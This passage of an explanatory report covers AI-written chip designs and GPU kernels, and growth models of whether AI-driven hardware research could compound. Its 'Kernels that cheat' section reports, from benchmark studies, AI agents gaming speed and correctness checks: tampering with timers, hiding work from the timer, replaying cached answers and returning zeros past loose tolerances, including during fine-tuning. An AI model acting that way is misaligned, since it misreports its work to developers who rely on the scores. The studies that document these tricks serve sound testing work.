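A company that can design chips quickly may still not want a new one every few months. Ho says OpenAI could run quick projects back to back but probably won't, because the technologies it needs won't be ready that often. Memory makers and foundries set much of that timetable. He adds, "I don't want to tape out something that is 2% better", because so small a gain wouldn't justify changing a fleet.

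Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company has a data centre with 100 old chips and no spare power, and it can buy 100 new chips that cost the same, draw the same power and do 2% more work. Replacing the old chips adds the capacity of two old chips for the price of 100. Installing the new chips at another site with its own power adds the capacity of 102. If the new chips are 50% better, replacement adds the capacity of 50 old chips and the new site adds that of 150. Replacement then starts to make sense for a company that, like OpenAI, has money but can't get more electricity.

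A company making a new chip must also pay for masks, test and qualify the chip, and adapt its software, however small the improvement. A 2% gain from a smaller multiplier is worth including in a chip the company already plans to make, but it doesn't justify making a new one. Savings of a few per cent found by AI therefore have to wait for the next planned generation.

A better chip can spread without replacing older ones as long as total computing capacity is growing. If capacity grows 4.1-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, chips less than a year old provide about three quarters of it, even if the company keeps all its old chips. If growth slowed to 20% a year, they would provide only a sixth, and a new design would take several years to account for most of the capacity.

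OpenAI plans to buy other chips besides Jalapeño, which further slows Jalapeño's spread. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights expects OpenAI to use Jalapeño chips for new or heavily used models, where they save the most money, and to leave its existing systems in place. According to Briefly, OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install ten gigawatts of custom chips between 2026 and 2029. The 300 megawatts under discussion would be 3% of that.

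OpenAI is designing Jalapeño's successors before Jalapeño reaches customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the second generation is approaching tape-out and the third is in development. Chip companies overlap generations in this way, which lets them release chips more often than once per cycle. But Jalapeño will arrive too late to supply much of the computing power behind the models that helped design the second generation. The third generation is the earliest that could benefit substantially from AI trained or run on Jalapeño.

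## AI writing the software for the chips it runs on

A new chip takes years to reach data centres, but new software can make the chips already there faster within days. In one test on the Jalapeño chip, OpenAI's team used AI models to improve the kernel, the small program that carries out a calculation, for attention. The calculation at first ran at 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit. About 40 hours later it ran at 88.94% on the same chip, according to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae.

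### What a kernel decides

A kernel determines the order of the work, where the data is stored and which part of the chip does each task. These choices determine how long the multipliers wait for data.

To multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 4-bit numbers, a chip computes each entry of the result by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adding up the products. The full multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, which Jalapeño could finish in 10.3 microseconds at its peak speed.

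The simplest kernel fetches a row and a column from memory for every entry it computes. Each multiplication and addition then needs two new 4-bit numbers, or one byte, so the chip does two operations per byte. Jalapeño needs to do 870 operations per byte to stay busy, so with this kernel it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory.

A better kernel uses tiling, which means computing a square block of entries together. Entries in the same row of the result need the same row of the first matrix, and entries in the same column need the same column of the second. For a two-by-two tile, the kernel fetches two rows and two columns instead of four of each, and larger tiles avoid more of these repeated fetches.

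| Tile | Operations per byte fetched | Time to fetch the data (microseconds) | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 2 | 4,460 | 0.23% |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 139 | 7% |
| 128 × 128 | 256 | 35 | 29% |
| 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 8.7 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the chip fetches and calculates at the same time, and it ignores the time to write the result. Scheduling determines whether fetching and calculating overlap. With the largest tiles, a kernel that fetches each batch of numbers before it starts calculating needs 8.7 + 10.3 = 19 microseconds, so the chip runs at 54% of its peak. If the kernel fetches the next batch while the multipliers work on the current one, the job takes little more than 10.3 microseconds.

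Bigger tiles aren't always better, though. The running totals for a 512 × 512 tile fill a megabyte at four bytes each, and they have to fit into the small memories beside the multipliers. A result 600 entries wide needs two such tiles across, which wastes 41% of their combined width. The best tile therefore depends on the shape of the matrices.

Tiling also speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. For 8,192 tokens of text, a simple kernel writes a table of 67 million scores to memory and then reads it back. A tiled kernel handles the table one piece at a time and never writes the full table to memory.

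Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of kernel tests from Nvidia, calculate the theoretical limit for each kernel like this:

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

One example kernel multiplies two matrices and adds a third on Nvidia's B200 GPU. It has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so faster memory wouldn't speed up the kernel.

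### Why this loop turns in days

AI systems improve kernels by automated search, as they do circuits, but scoring a kernel is faster and more accurate. PrefixRL needed about 36 seconds of synthesis to score an adder, and the result was only an estimate. A kernel runs on the real chip, so its speed can be measured directly. Lin and colleagues run each kernel 180 times, including warm-up runs, which takes about 11 milliseconds for a 0.06-millisecond kernel. Writing and compiling the next version takes much longer, but an agent can still try many versions in a day.

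A second program checks that the kernel's outputs match those of a slow, trusted version. This check is weaker than the formal proofs engineers use for circuits, because it covers only the inputs someone chose. It also has to allow small differences, since two correct kernels can round numbers differently.

A new kernel also requires no manufacturing. Once the kernel passes its tests, a company can copy it to every chip of the same type, and can go back to the old one if a fault appears later.

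### What AI-written kernels have gained

The attention kernel on Jalapeño went from 0.31% of the chip's peak to 88.94%, a 287-fold speedup that mostly reflects a poor starting point. A matrix kernel with no tiling would reach 0.23%, so the 0.31% version was probably a first draft. The final result is more impressive, since few kernels get that close to the limit in Nvidia's tests.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that AI-written kernels for selected blocks of its GPT-OSS model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by its own experts. The blocks handle attention and "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. If the AI's version of a block is 1.8 times as fast, the experts' version reached at most 56% of the maximum possible speed for the same calculation. But the experts had at most about three months to tune their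 kernels on real hardware, because the first chips arrived only in May. OpenAI also chose which blocks to report, and it says the figures don't apply to the full model.

The same team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra to get three open-weight models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. None of the three was in the original production plan. Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that when kernel work began in May, he and his colleagues "were shocked at how much better Codex was". He also stressed that talented engineers guided it.

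In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve improved on expert-written rules for choosing the tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues reported that the new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini models.

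In a related test, Anthropic has Claude speed up code that trains a small AI model. The company reports that Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Unless Claude found a way to do less calculation, the original code used at most 2% of the hardware's computing capacity. Code for training a commercial model is unlikely to be that inefficient, so the figures are better evidence of Claude's growing skill than of faster training at Anthropic.

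### Kernels that cheat

All these gains depend on accurate measurements, and AI systems often find ways to score well without writing a better kernel. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 kernels for this reason, 14.5% of everything their agents submitted.

The most common trick, in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 kernels tampered with functions such as the one that reports the running time. A hundred moved work to a second queue that the timer didn't cover. Sixty-seven saved the correct answer during the correctness check and copied it out during the timed runs.

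Cheating is a particular problem when developers use the score to train a model, because the training rewards it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating that appeared during such training. In one, the model's program called the standard version of the operation it was supposed to replace. In another, the program did the same and then passed the output through a custom kernel that only copied it.

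A loose correctness test can let through a kernel that does nothing. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found this flaw in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench accepts an answer of zero if the correct value is below 0.01, so a kernel that should return 1,000 probabilities of about 0.001 each can return 1,000 zeros and pass. Two AI-written kernels passed because of this flaw. KernelBench's cheating detector missed them because it checks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels didn't make any.

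A kernel that scores well on a benchmark by doing work that the timer misses, or by returning zeros, is useless in a real product. The missed work still takes time, and the zeros can ruin the model's answers. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a complete language model. It measures how long users wait for the first token and for each later one, and whether the model's answers stay accurate. The timer runs as a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

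### What stricter tests find

Many AI-written kernels are still faster than PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, after testers close the loopholes. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) lets PyTorch use a faster number format called TF32 and checks the kernels' correctness on four kinds of hidden input. Kernels from five models passed these tests and beat PyTorch in 453 cases, and a further audit confirmed cheating in only six. The 453 cases are a little over a third of the total if every model attempted all the problems except three excluded as flawed.

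Beating PyTorch is a low bar, however. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch's version and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows. They score each kernel by how much of the gap between PyTorch's version and the hardware limit it closes, with 0.5 for matching PyTorch and 1 for reaching the limit.

The agents' median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch's time and the limit. If PyTorch takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel with that score takes 68. Few kernels reached the limit. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so agents that write lower-level code might get closer.

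*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports the least encouraging results. A model asked to speed up 11 working kernels made no gains in two rounds. It returned one kernel unchanged even though that kernel was 67 times slower than the baseline. Trying 12 tile settings on each of nine kernels gained 1.2% overall, mostly because the model's original setting was already the best or within 2% of the best on seven of them.

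These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because two rounds are a very short search compared with 40 hours of work on one kernel, and OpenAI's engineers guided its models. But the results suggest that a developer can't count on getting faster code just by asking a model for it.

### The ceiling

A kernel at 88.94% of the limit can become at most about 12% faster, however good the next AI model is. Further speedup requires changing the calculation or the chip.

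A new algorithm can lower the calculated minimum running time by needing fewer operations or moving fewer bytes. For example, if memory bandwidth limits the speed of attention, storing the KV cache in half as many bits nearly halves the time, provided the model stays accurate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel might also beat their calculated minimum by exploiting repeated or structured data, because the formula doesn't account for the values of the numbers.

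A new chip raises the maximum speed by calculating or supplying data faster. But it also needs new kernels, and OpenAI says each new family of models does too. Much of the work on kernels therefore has to be redone, and the gains don't compound from one chip to the next. If engineers' kernels reach 60% of the maximum speed on every chip and AI's reach 90%, each chip does 1.5 times as much work as it would with the engineers' kernels, but the improvement from one chip to the next is no larger.

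Engineers may still need AI to hold that level. Lin and colleagues argue that engineers working by hand can't keep up indefinitely, because each GPU generation adds features and AI models keep getting more complex. Without AI, chips might run increasingly far below their limits.

### Designing chips for AI to program

OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño to be a "clear, predictable programming target for both humans and AI". A GPU's caches automatically select which data to keep nearby, and many parts of the chip compete for the same memory, so the effect of changing a kernel can be hard to predict. Delays are more predictable on Jalapeño because each of its 64 slices has its own memory, according to Tom's Hardware. The programmer specifies where data goes and when it moves between slices, so an AI system editing a kernel can more easily predict the effect.

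The drawback is that the programmer has more to decide. The matrix example has 64 tiles of 512 × 512, so each slice could compute one. But the eight tiles in a row all need the same part of the first matrix, and the kernel has to specify which slice stores it and when the others receive it. According to TechInsights, OpenAI uses Codex to find a suitable kernel and data-fetching pattern for each matrix shape. TechInsights still considers the maturity of Jalapeño's software a weak point.

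Writing software gives AI another way to improve chips. Caches and the circuits that manage them take up space and use energy, and chip designers include them partly because people find it hard to control every movement of data. If AI can write that control code easily, designers can choose simpler hardware and use the space for more arithmetic or memory. Part of a chip's efficiency could then come from AI even if people had designed every circuit. OpenAI hasn't said how much of Jalapeño's efficiency came from simplifying hardware this way.

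Kernels also help engineers decide what the next chip needs. Lin and colleagues say that hardware designers learn which features to add from the kernels that new AI models require, and that those features then allow better kernels. If most of a chip's kernels run close to its memory-bandwidth limit, for example, its successor needs more bandwidth rather than more multipliers. OpenAI's engineers can learn this within days of writing a good kernel, but they can't act on it until they design another chip. The second generation of Jalapeño was approaching tape-out by the end of September 2026, so they had only about four months to apply what they learned from running kernels on the first.

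## Whether the gains feed on themselves

AI has made some chips smaller, sped up their design and improved the software they run, but each of these could be a one-off gain. For progress to accelerate, better chips must help AI find further improvements enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them. Figures on past chip research suggest that progress could accelerate if AI did a large enough share of the research, but no published case yet shows the gains compounding.

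### The growth model

The standard model uses H for chip efficiency, meaning how much computation a dollar's worth of chips can do, and R for the research effort that goes into raising it:

growth rate of H = a × R^λ × H^(−β)

The constant a only sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much a bigger research team helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly the work gets harder. If β is 1, a team of fixed size makes progress half as fast once chips are twice as efficient.

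Now suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed budget of chips. Chips that are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to H. Putting H in place of R gives

growth rate of H = a × H^λ × H^(−β) = a × H^(λ−β)

As chips improve, the growth rate rises if λ/β is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this ratio, written r, for the returns to research. It equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

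If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 24 months, each later doubling takes 24 months multiplied by the difficulty and divided by the effort.

| Doubling | AI research effort | Difficulty if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 0.5 | Difficulty if β = 1.5 | Months if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Second | 2 | 1.4 | 17 | 2.8 | 34 |
| Third | 4 | 2.0 | 12 | 8.0 | 48 |

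With β at 0.5, r is 2 and the three doublings take 53 months. With β at 1.5, r is 0.67 and they take 106 months. In both cases AI improves chips and the better chips run more AI, but progress accelerates only when β is 0.5. The loop still helps when β is 1.5, because the third doubling takes 48 months instead of the 192 it would have taken if research effort had stayed at its original level.

### Returns to chip research since 1971

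The best-known evidence on β comes from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared this growth with the research behind it from 1971 to 2014. The paper added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by skilled workers' wages to find how many researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year.

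If 18 times the effort produces the same growth rate, the work must have become 18 times as hard. Difficulty in the model is H^β, which grows β times as fast as H. With λ at 1, that gives

β × 35% = 6.8%, so β ≈ 0.2 and r = λ/β ≈ 5

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Transistor counts doubled 21.5 times in 43 years, while effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of transistor counts.

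A return of 5 is consistent with the paper's title. The work became 18 times as hard while transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, so research effort that grew as fast as transistor counts would have far outpaced the difficulty. Semiconductors had the lowest β of any field for which Bloom and colleagues calculated a positive one. For the US economy as a whole they found a β of 3.4, which makes r only about 0.3.

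The estimate of r doesn't depend on λ being 1. If λ is 0.75, the same data give a β of about 0.15, and r is still 5. The estimate depends more on which spending counts as chip research. Other ways of counting across the industry put the rise in effort between 8-fold and 26-fold, so r could be from 4.6 to 7.2. Intel's research grew 347-fold from a tiny base, and even that gives an r of about 2.5.

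*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also starts from an r of about 5. The figure comes from Davidson's earlier work on computation per dollar, which is closer to what AI developers care about than transistor counts are. The paper then adjusts the figure for a future in which AI does all the thinking.

| Adjustment | Estimated r |
|---|---|
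| All inputs to hardware research | about 5 |
| Thinking only, assumed to be 60% of the inputs | about 3 |
| Better chips can also train a more capable AI | about 6 |
| The easiest improvements run out | about 4 |
| The technology approaches physical limits | lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

The estimate doubles from 3 to 6 because more efficient chips let developers both run more AI researchers and train better ones. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that AI-driven research on chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself at very roughly 65%, compared with about 50% for software. They call their paper a rough research note, and the last two adjustments are judgements. The odds also assume that no regulation or other human obstacle slows the work.

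### How well the estimate fits AI chip design

Both estimates cover far more than chip design. Bloom and colleagues counted research on manufacturing processes and equipment, which produced most of the reduction in transistor size. Davidson and colleagues include all the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. An AI system that designs better multipliers doesn't make transistors smaller, and neither paper estimates the return to design alone.

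That return was probably high in the past, too. Nvidia's chief scientist credits number formats, instructions and sparsity with gains between 2012 and 2024 that multiply to 800-fold. If r had been as low as 1, Nvidia's effort on these improvements would also have had to rise 800-fold, which is hard to believe. But designers have nearly used up the gains from number formats and instructions, so another 800-fold gain will probably take much more effort, if they can reach it at all.

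Bloom and colleagues' data also end in 2014, but the industry-wide estimate of r would stay above 1 even if progress had slowed considerably since then. If transistor counts now doubled only every four years while research effort kept growing by 6.8% a year, r would be about 2.5. It would fall to 1 if transistor counts doubled only once a decade.

Another problem is that a feedback loop was already running during those years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that better chips power better chip-design tools. These tools made each engineer more productive, but Bloom and colleagues counted only research spending, so their data may make β look too low. If effective effort, including the help from better tools, had doubled six times instead of 4.2, r would be 3.6. The history also shows that a loop can run for decades without speeding up progress,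 since transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate and companies had to keep adding researchers to sustain it.

Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as chips approach physical limits, so any acceleration would level off. They defer partly to experts who think the current kind of chip is already close to its limits. A new kind of chip might have more room for improvement, but neither the history of silicon transistors nor AI's success with multipliers shows how hard it would be to develop.

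### When AI can't supply everything

Chip researchers need more than labour. They also need test wafers, measuring equipment and time in a factory, and a more efficient chip doesn't provide any of these. A standard way to combine the inputs is

R = L^s × F^(1−s)

Here L is AI labour, F is everything else and s is labour's share of the inputs, which economists often estimate from spending. If F stays fixed while L grows in proportion to H, the growth rate depends on H^(sλ−β), and progress accelerates only if s × r is greater than 1. If r is 5, AI labour must therefore make up more than a fifth of all inputs to chip research. The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and the first doubling again takes 24 months.

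| What AI labour supplies | First doubling (months) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 24 | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| 60% of inputs, with the rest fixed | 24 | 18.2 | 13.8 |
| 10% of inputs, with the rest fixed | 24 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Any amount, but fixed factory time limits progress | 24 | 27.6 | 31.7 |

If AI supplies every input, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after 56 months. That can't happen, so the formula must stop working before then.

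If AI supplies 10% of the inputs, each doubling takes longer than the last, although r is still 5 for the industry as a whole. This may be the closest case to an AI that can design circuits but can't develop manufacturing processes. In the last row, AI labour can't substitute for factory time at all. If factory time grew by 6.8% a year, chips would improve by 35% a year, as they did under Moore's Law, no matter how many AI researchers there were.

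There is also a limit to how fast AI researchers can make progress by working in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one improvement before they know what to try next. Researchers can raise this limit with better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many ideas at once. But Trammell finds that if the tools improve too slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Chip research seems especially prone to this problem, since each experiment on a manufacturing process can take months.

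Progress on one part of a chip can stall because of another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts" in which AI rapidly improves one algorithm until a different one limits further progress. Their formula also applies to chips. Suppose a chip spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory, and AI doubles the speed of the arithmetic three times. The first doubling makes the chip 33% faster, the second another 20% and the third another 11%. Even infinitely fast arithmetic could only double the chip's overall speed, so AI would also have to improve the memory for the gains to continue.

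Better designs also take time to help the next round of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay together with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty. The first row of the table assumes that AI researchers get each better chip immediately. If they had to wait 41 months, as long as Jalapeño is due to take from first work to volume production, their computing power would not rise until then. The second doubling would take about 26 months instead of 13.8. Acceleration could still come later, but much more gradually.

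### An estimate for AI software

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated whether AI research can already sustain its own acceleration through better algorithms, with computing power held fixed. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is

return to research × ECI points gained from better algorithms × extra research effort per ECI point

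The loop sustains acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research, the ECI points gained each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, and the fractional increase in research effort from each ECI point. The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on them have both roughly tripled each year. The second number is about 6.5. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1.

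Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by comparing two Claude models 16 ECI points apart. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The loop is probably weaker still, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

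The result is sensitive to the figure for algorithmic progress. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms have recently become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold.

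In a post for METR (2026), two members of the paper's team call the estimate "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration and ask AI companies to publish more of the necessary data. Naam, who was not on the team, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

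METR's later study of Anthropic might seem to contradict both, since it found progress running at about twice the earlier pace. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and doesn't think extra computing power explains the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports an objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

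A doubled pace is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' result, because a loop below their threshold can still make research much faster. The threshold is for acceleration that would continue without more people or computing power, whereas Anthropic keeps adding computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware to future work, but their formula can be roughly applied to chips because better chips, like better algorithms, let a developer do more with the same money. If the return to chip research is 5 instead of 1, each ECI point needs to raise effective effort on chips by only about 3%. Over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make chip research about 1.6 times as productive across the entire industry, including manufacturing processes and equipment. The published gains are mostly in design, and nobody has published such a figure for the whole industry.

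The loops can also support each other. On Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, software already supplies a little over half the feedback needed, so hardware would only have to supply the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that feed one another. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth still becomes explosive within six years. AI-designed chips could therefore contribute to an acceleration even if they couldn't sustain one alone.

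### What compounding would look like

A developer could test for compounding by training two models with the same method, data and budget, one on ordinary chips and the other on chips that AI had improved. The second model would get more computation for the money. The developer would then give both models the same unfamiliar chip-design tasks, with equal time and the same tools. If the second model found larger savings, or found them sooner, the better chips would have helped improve the next ones.

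To show acceleration, the developer would also have to manufacture chips from the new designs, train another model on them and repeat the comparison. Each doubling of chip efficiency would have to take less time than the last. The developer would also have to keep spending on people and factories constant, or subtract the effect of any change.

Today's gains are probably too small for even the first comparison to give a clear result. The area savings in Jalapeño's circuits could make room for at most 11% more arithmetic. If every chip used for training gained that much, and the model got 11% more computation as a result, it would score about 0.7 of an ECI point higher and provide about 6% more research effort, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Variation between runs of the same design agent could easily hide an effect that small.

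AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which by the same calculation would add less than a tenth of an ECI point. That gain came from software, and no chip company has published an equivalent figure for an AI-designed circuit or layout.

### The record so far

Later models score higher on chip-design tasks, as OpenAI's RISC-V tests showed. But developers gave the newer models better training methods and more computing power, most of it from buying extra chips. The higher scores show that AI is getting better at chip design, but not that AI-designed chips are the reason.

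Google comes closest to a counter-example. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs that AlphaChip helped lay out, and AlphaEvolve used Gemini to rewrite a circuit for a later TPU. Google may therefore have completed every step of the loop. But it hasn't shown that AlphaChip's layouts made Gemini more capable, and ordinary synthesis tools would have found the circuit improvement. AlphaChip's growing lead over Google's engineers isn't evidence of compounding either, because training on more chip blocks could explain it.

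The counterintuitive TPU circuit that Google's chief scientist credits to AlphaEvolve is harder to judge. It would be evidence of compounding if it saved much more than the earlier rewrite and if training on better TPUs enabled a Gemini model to find it. Google hasn't compared the circuit with what an older Gemini model would have found.

The other companies offer less evidence that the gains compound. Nvidia's AI-designed circuits probably filled too little of its Hopper GPUs to make a noticeable difference to the models that developers trained on them. OpenAI hasn't had time to complete the feedback loop with Jalapeño, and Architect Labs' experiment on Redwood left the model itself unchanged.

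No published case shows an AI-improved chip making a model more capable and that model then improving the next chip by a larger amount. This is only weak evidence that the gains can't compound, because AI has designed only small parts of the chips now in use, those chips took years to arrive, and companies have had little reason to publish the comparisons that would reveal an effect.

Developers could test part of the loop now without manufacturing anything. They could give the same circuit to models that differ only in training computation and measure how much the savings rise with each doubling of that computation. Trammell suggests a related experiment for AI research, in which progressively larger groups of agents work on one problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Using a chip block as the problem would show how much a design improves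 when AI has more computing power.

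## What the loop would do to the pace of AI progress

AI-designed chips can make AI advances arrive sooner even if the gains never compound. The size of the effect depends on whether AI improves chips once, adds the same extra gain to every generation, or adds a larger gain each time.

### A one-off gain, faster growth and acceleration

OpenAI's models improved blocks of AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14%. Suppose, generously, that every new AI chip did 14% more work per dollar as a result. The time saved is

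years saved = log(1 + gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The answer depends on which trend the gain is measured against. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Trend | Growth per year | Time saved by a 14% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | 17 weeks |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 7 weeks |
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× | 4 weeks |

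Chips would be 17 weeks ahead of their usual schedule. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% for yearly growth in performance per dollar, so the lead could be anywhere from 13 to 22 weeks. The world would reach a given level of new computing power only seven weeks sooner, because companies also buy more chips each year and would soon have reached that level anyway.

The effect on AI itself is smaller still. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a model trained with 14% more computation would score about 0.85 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models' scores rise 14 points a year, so the improvement equals about three weeks of progress. After that, progress would continue at its previous pace.

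The next table compares this one-off gain with two stronger effects. It assumes a new generation of chips every two years and gives their performance relative to chips designed without AI.

| Effect of AI on chips | After 2 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain of 14% | 1.14× | 1.14× | 1.14× |
| An extra 14% in every generation | 1.14× | 1.48× | 1.93× |
| An extra gain that starts at 14% and grows by half each generation | 1.14× | 1.81× | 4.56× |

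An extra 14% in every generation would raise the growth of computing power from 2.5-fold to about 2.67-fold a year, putting it nearly nine months ahead of the old trend after ten years. Growth would accelerate only if the extra gain itself kept growing, in which case computing power would be 20 months ahead after ten years and still pulling away.

All three cases look the same after two years. AMD's 14% is a first result, so it can't show which case is under way. Finding out could take three generations of chips.

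The longer record shows no acceleration so far. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. The average for all AI chips since 2023 is the same. Nvidia has used AI-designed circuits since its Hopper generation, and they haven't visibly changed the trend. The nine-year rate is weak evidence, though, because it compares only two chips. Progress also comes in spurts, so one fast generation wouldn't be strong evidence of acceleration.

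Even a large, permanent speed-up in chip progress would have a moderate effect on AI progress. If AI doubled the pace of all chip progress, performance per dollar would grow by 122% a year instead of 49%. By the same conversion, the best models would then gain about 16.6 ECI points a year instead of 14, roughly a fifth more. The effect is limited because most of the growth in training computation comes from spending, which rises 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. The estimate may be too low, since cheaper computation could also attract more spending and let researchers run more experiments.

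### Forethought's three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought describe three feedback loops, which they expect to start in order of delay, shortest first. The chip technology loop is second.

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before the next round benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, model structures and code | Days for code, months for a new model |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Months at best, and more than two years for most of Jalapeño's output after tape-out |
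| Chip production | The number of factories, machines and power plants | Years |

The chip production loop needs robots or a lot of human labour as well as clever AI, because someone has to build the factories. If it started, AI could increase the number of chips as well as their quality. Forethought calls an acceleration driven by all three loops a "full-stack" intelligence explosion.

Its researchers estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by software efficiency, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits, which would leave a lot of room for progress to accelerate. Training computation now grows fivefold a year and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so at today's pace the growth would take 17 to 26 years.

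By a rough calculation, an ideal chip could do about 600,000 times as much work per watt as Jalapeño, a gain of 19 doublings. Jalapeño uses about 0.05 picojoules for each 4-bit operation at its rated power. Under Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and the calculation assumes that each operation erases 30 bits. Chips that avoided erasing bits could in theory do better. Building more chips could supply further growth, since the largest data centres use about a gigawatt and the Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight. The room for improvement in software is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how little computation a given ability requires.

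Growth would have to stop at these limits, but it might stop before reaching them. Nobody knows how to build a chip close to Landauer's limit. It is also unclear what a model with 10^20 times today's effective compute could do, because no developer has observed more than a small part of that range.

The order of the loops is also uncertain. If software researchers soon need more computation for their experiments, the software loop will stall until new chips arrive, and the loops will then advance together. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* summarises research on such loops, but it assumes that AI capabilities keep advancing and doesn't assess when AI could do a worker's whole job. Forethought's argument depends on the same assumption. Today's chip-design tools do a small part of the work in one loop, whereas the strongest conclusions concern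 AI that can do nearly all of it.

### Forecasts with and without the hardware loop

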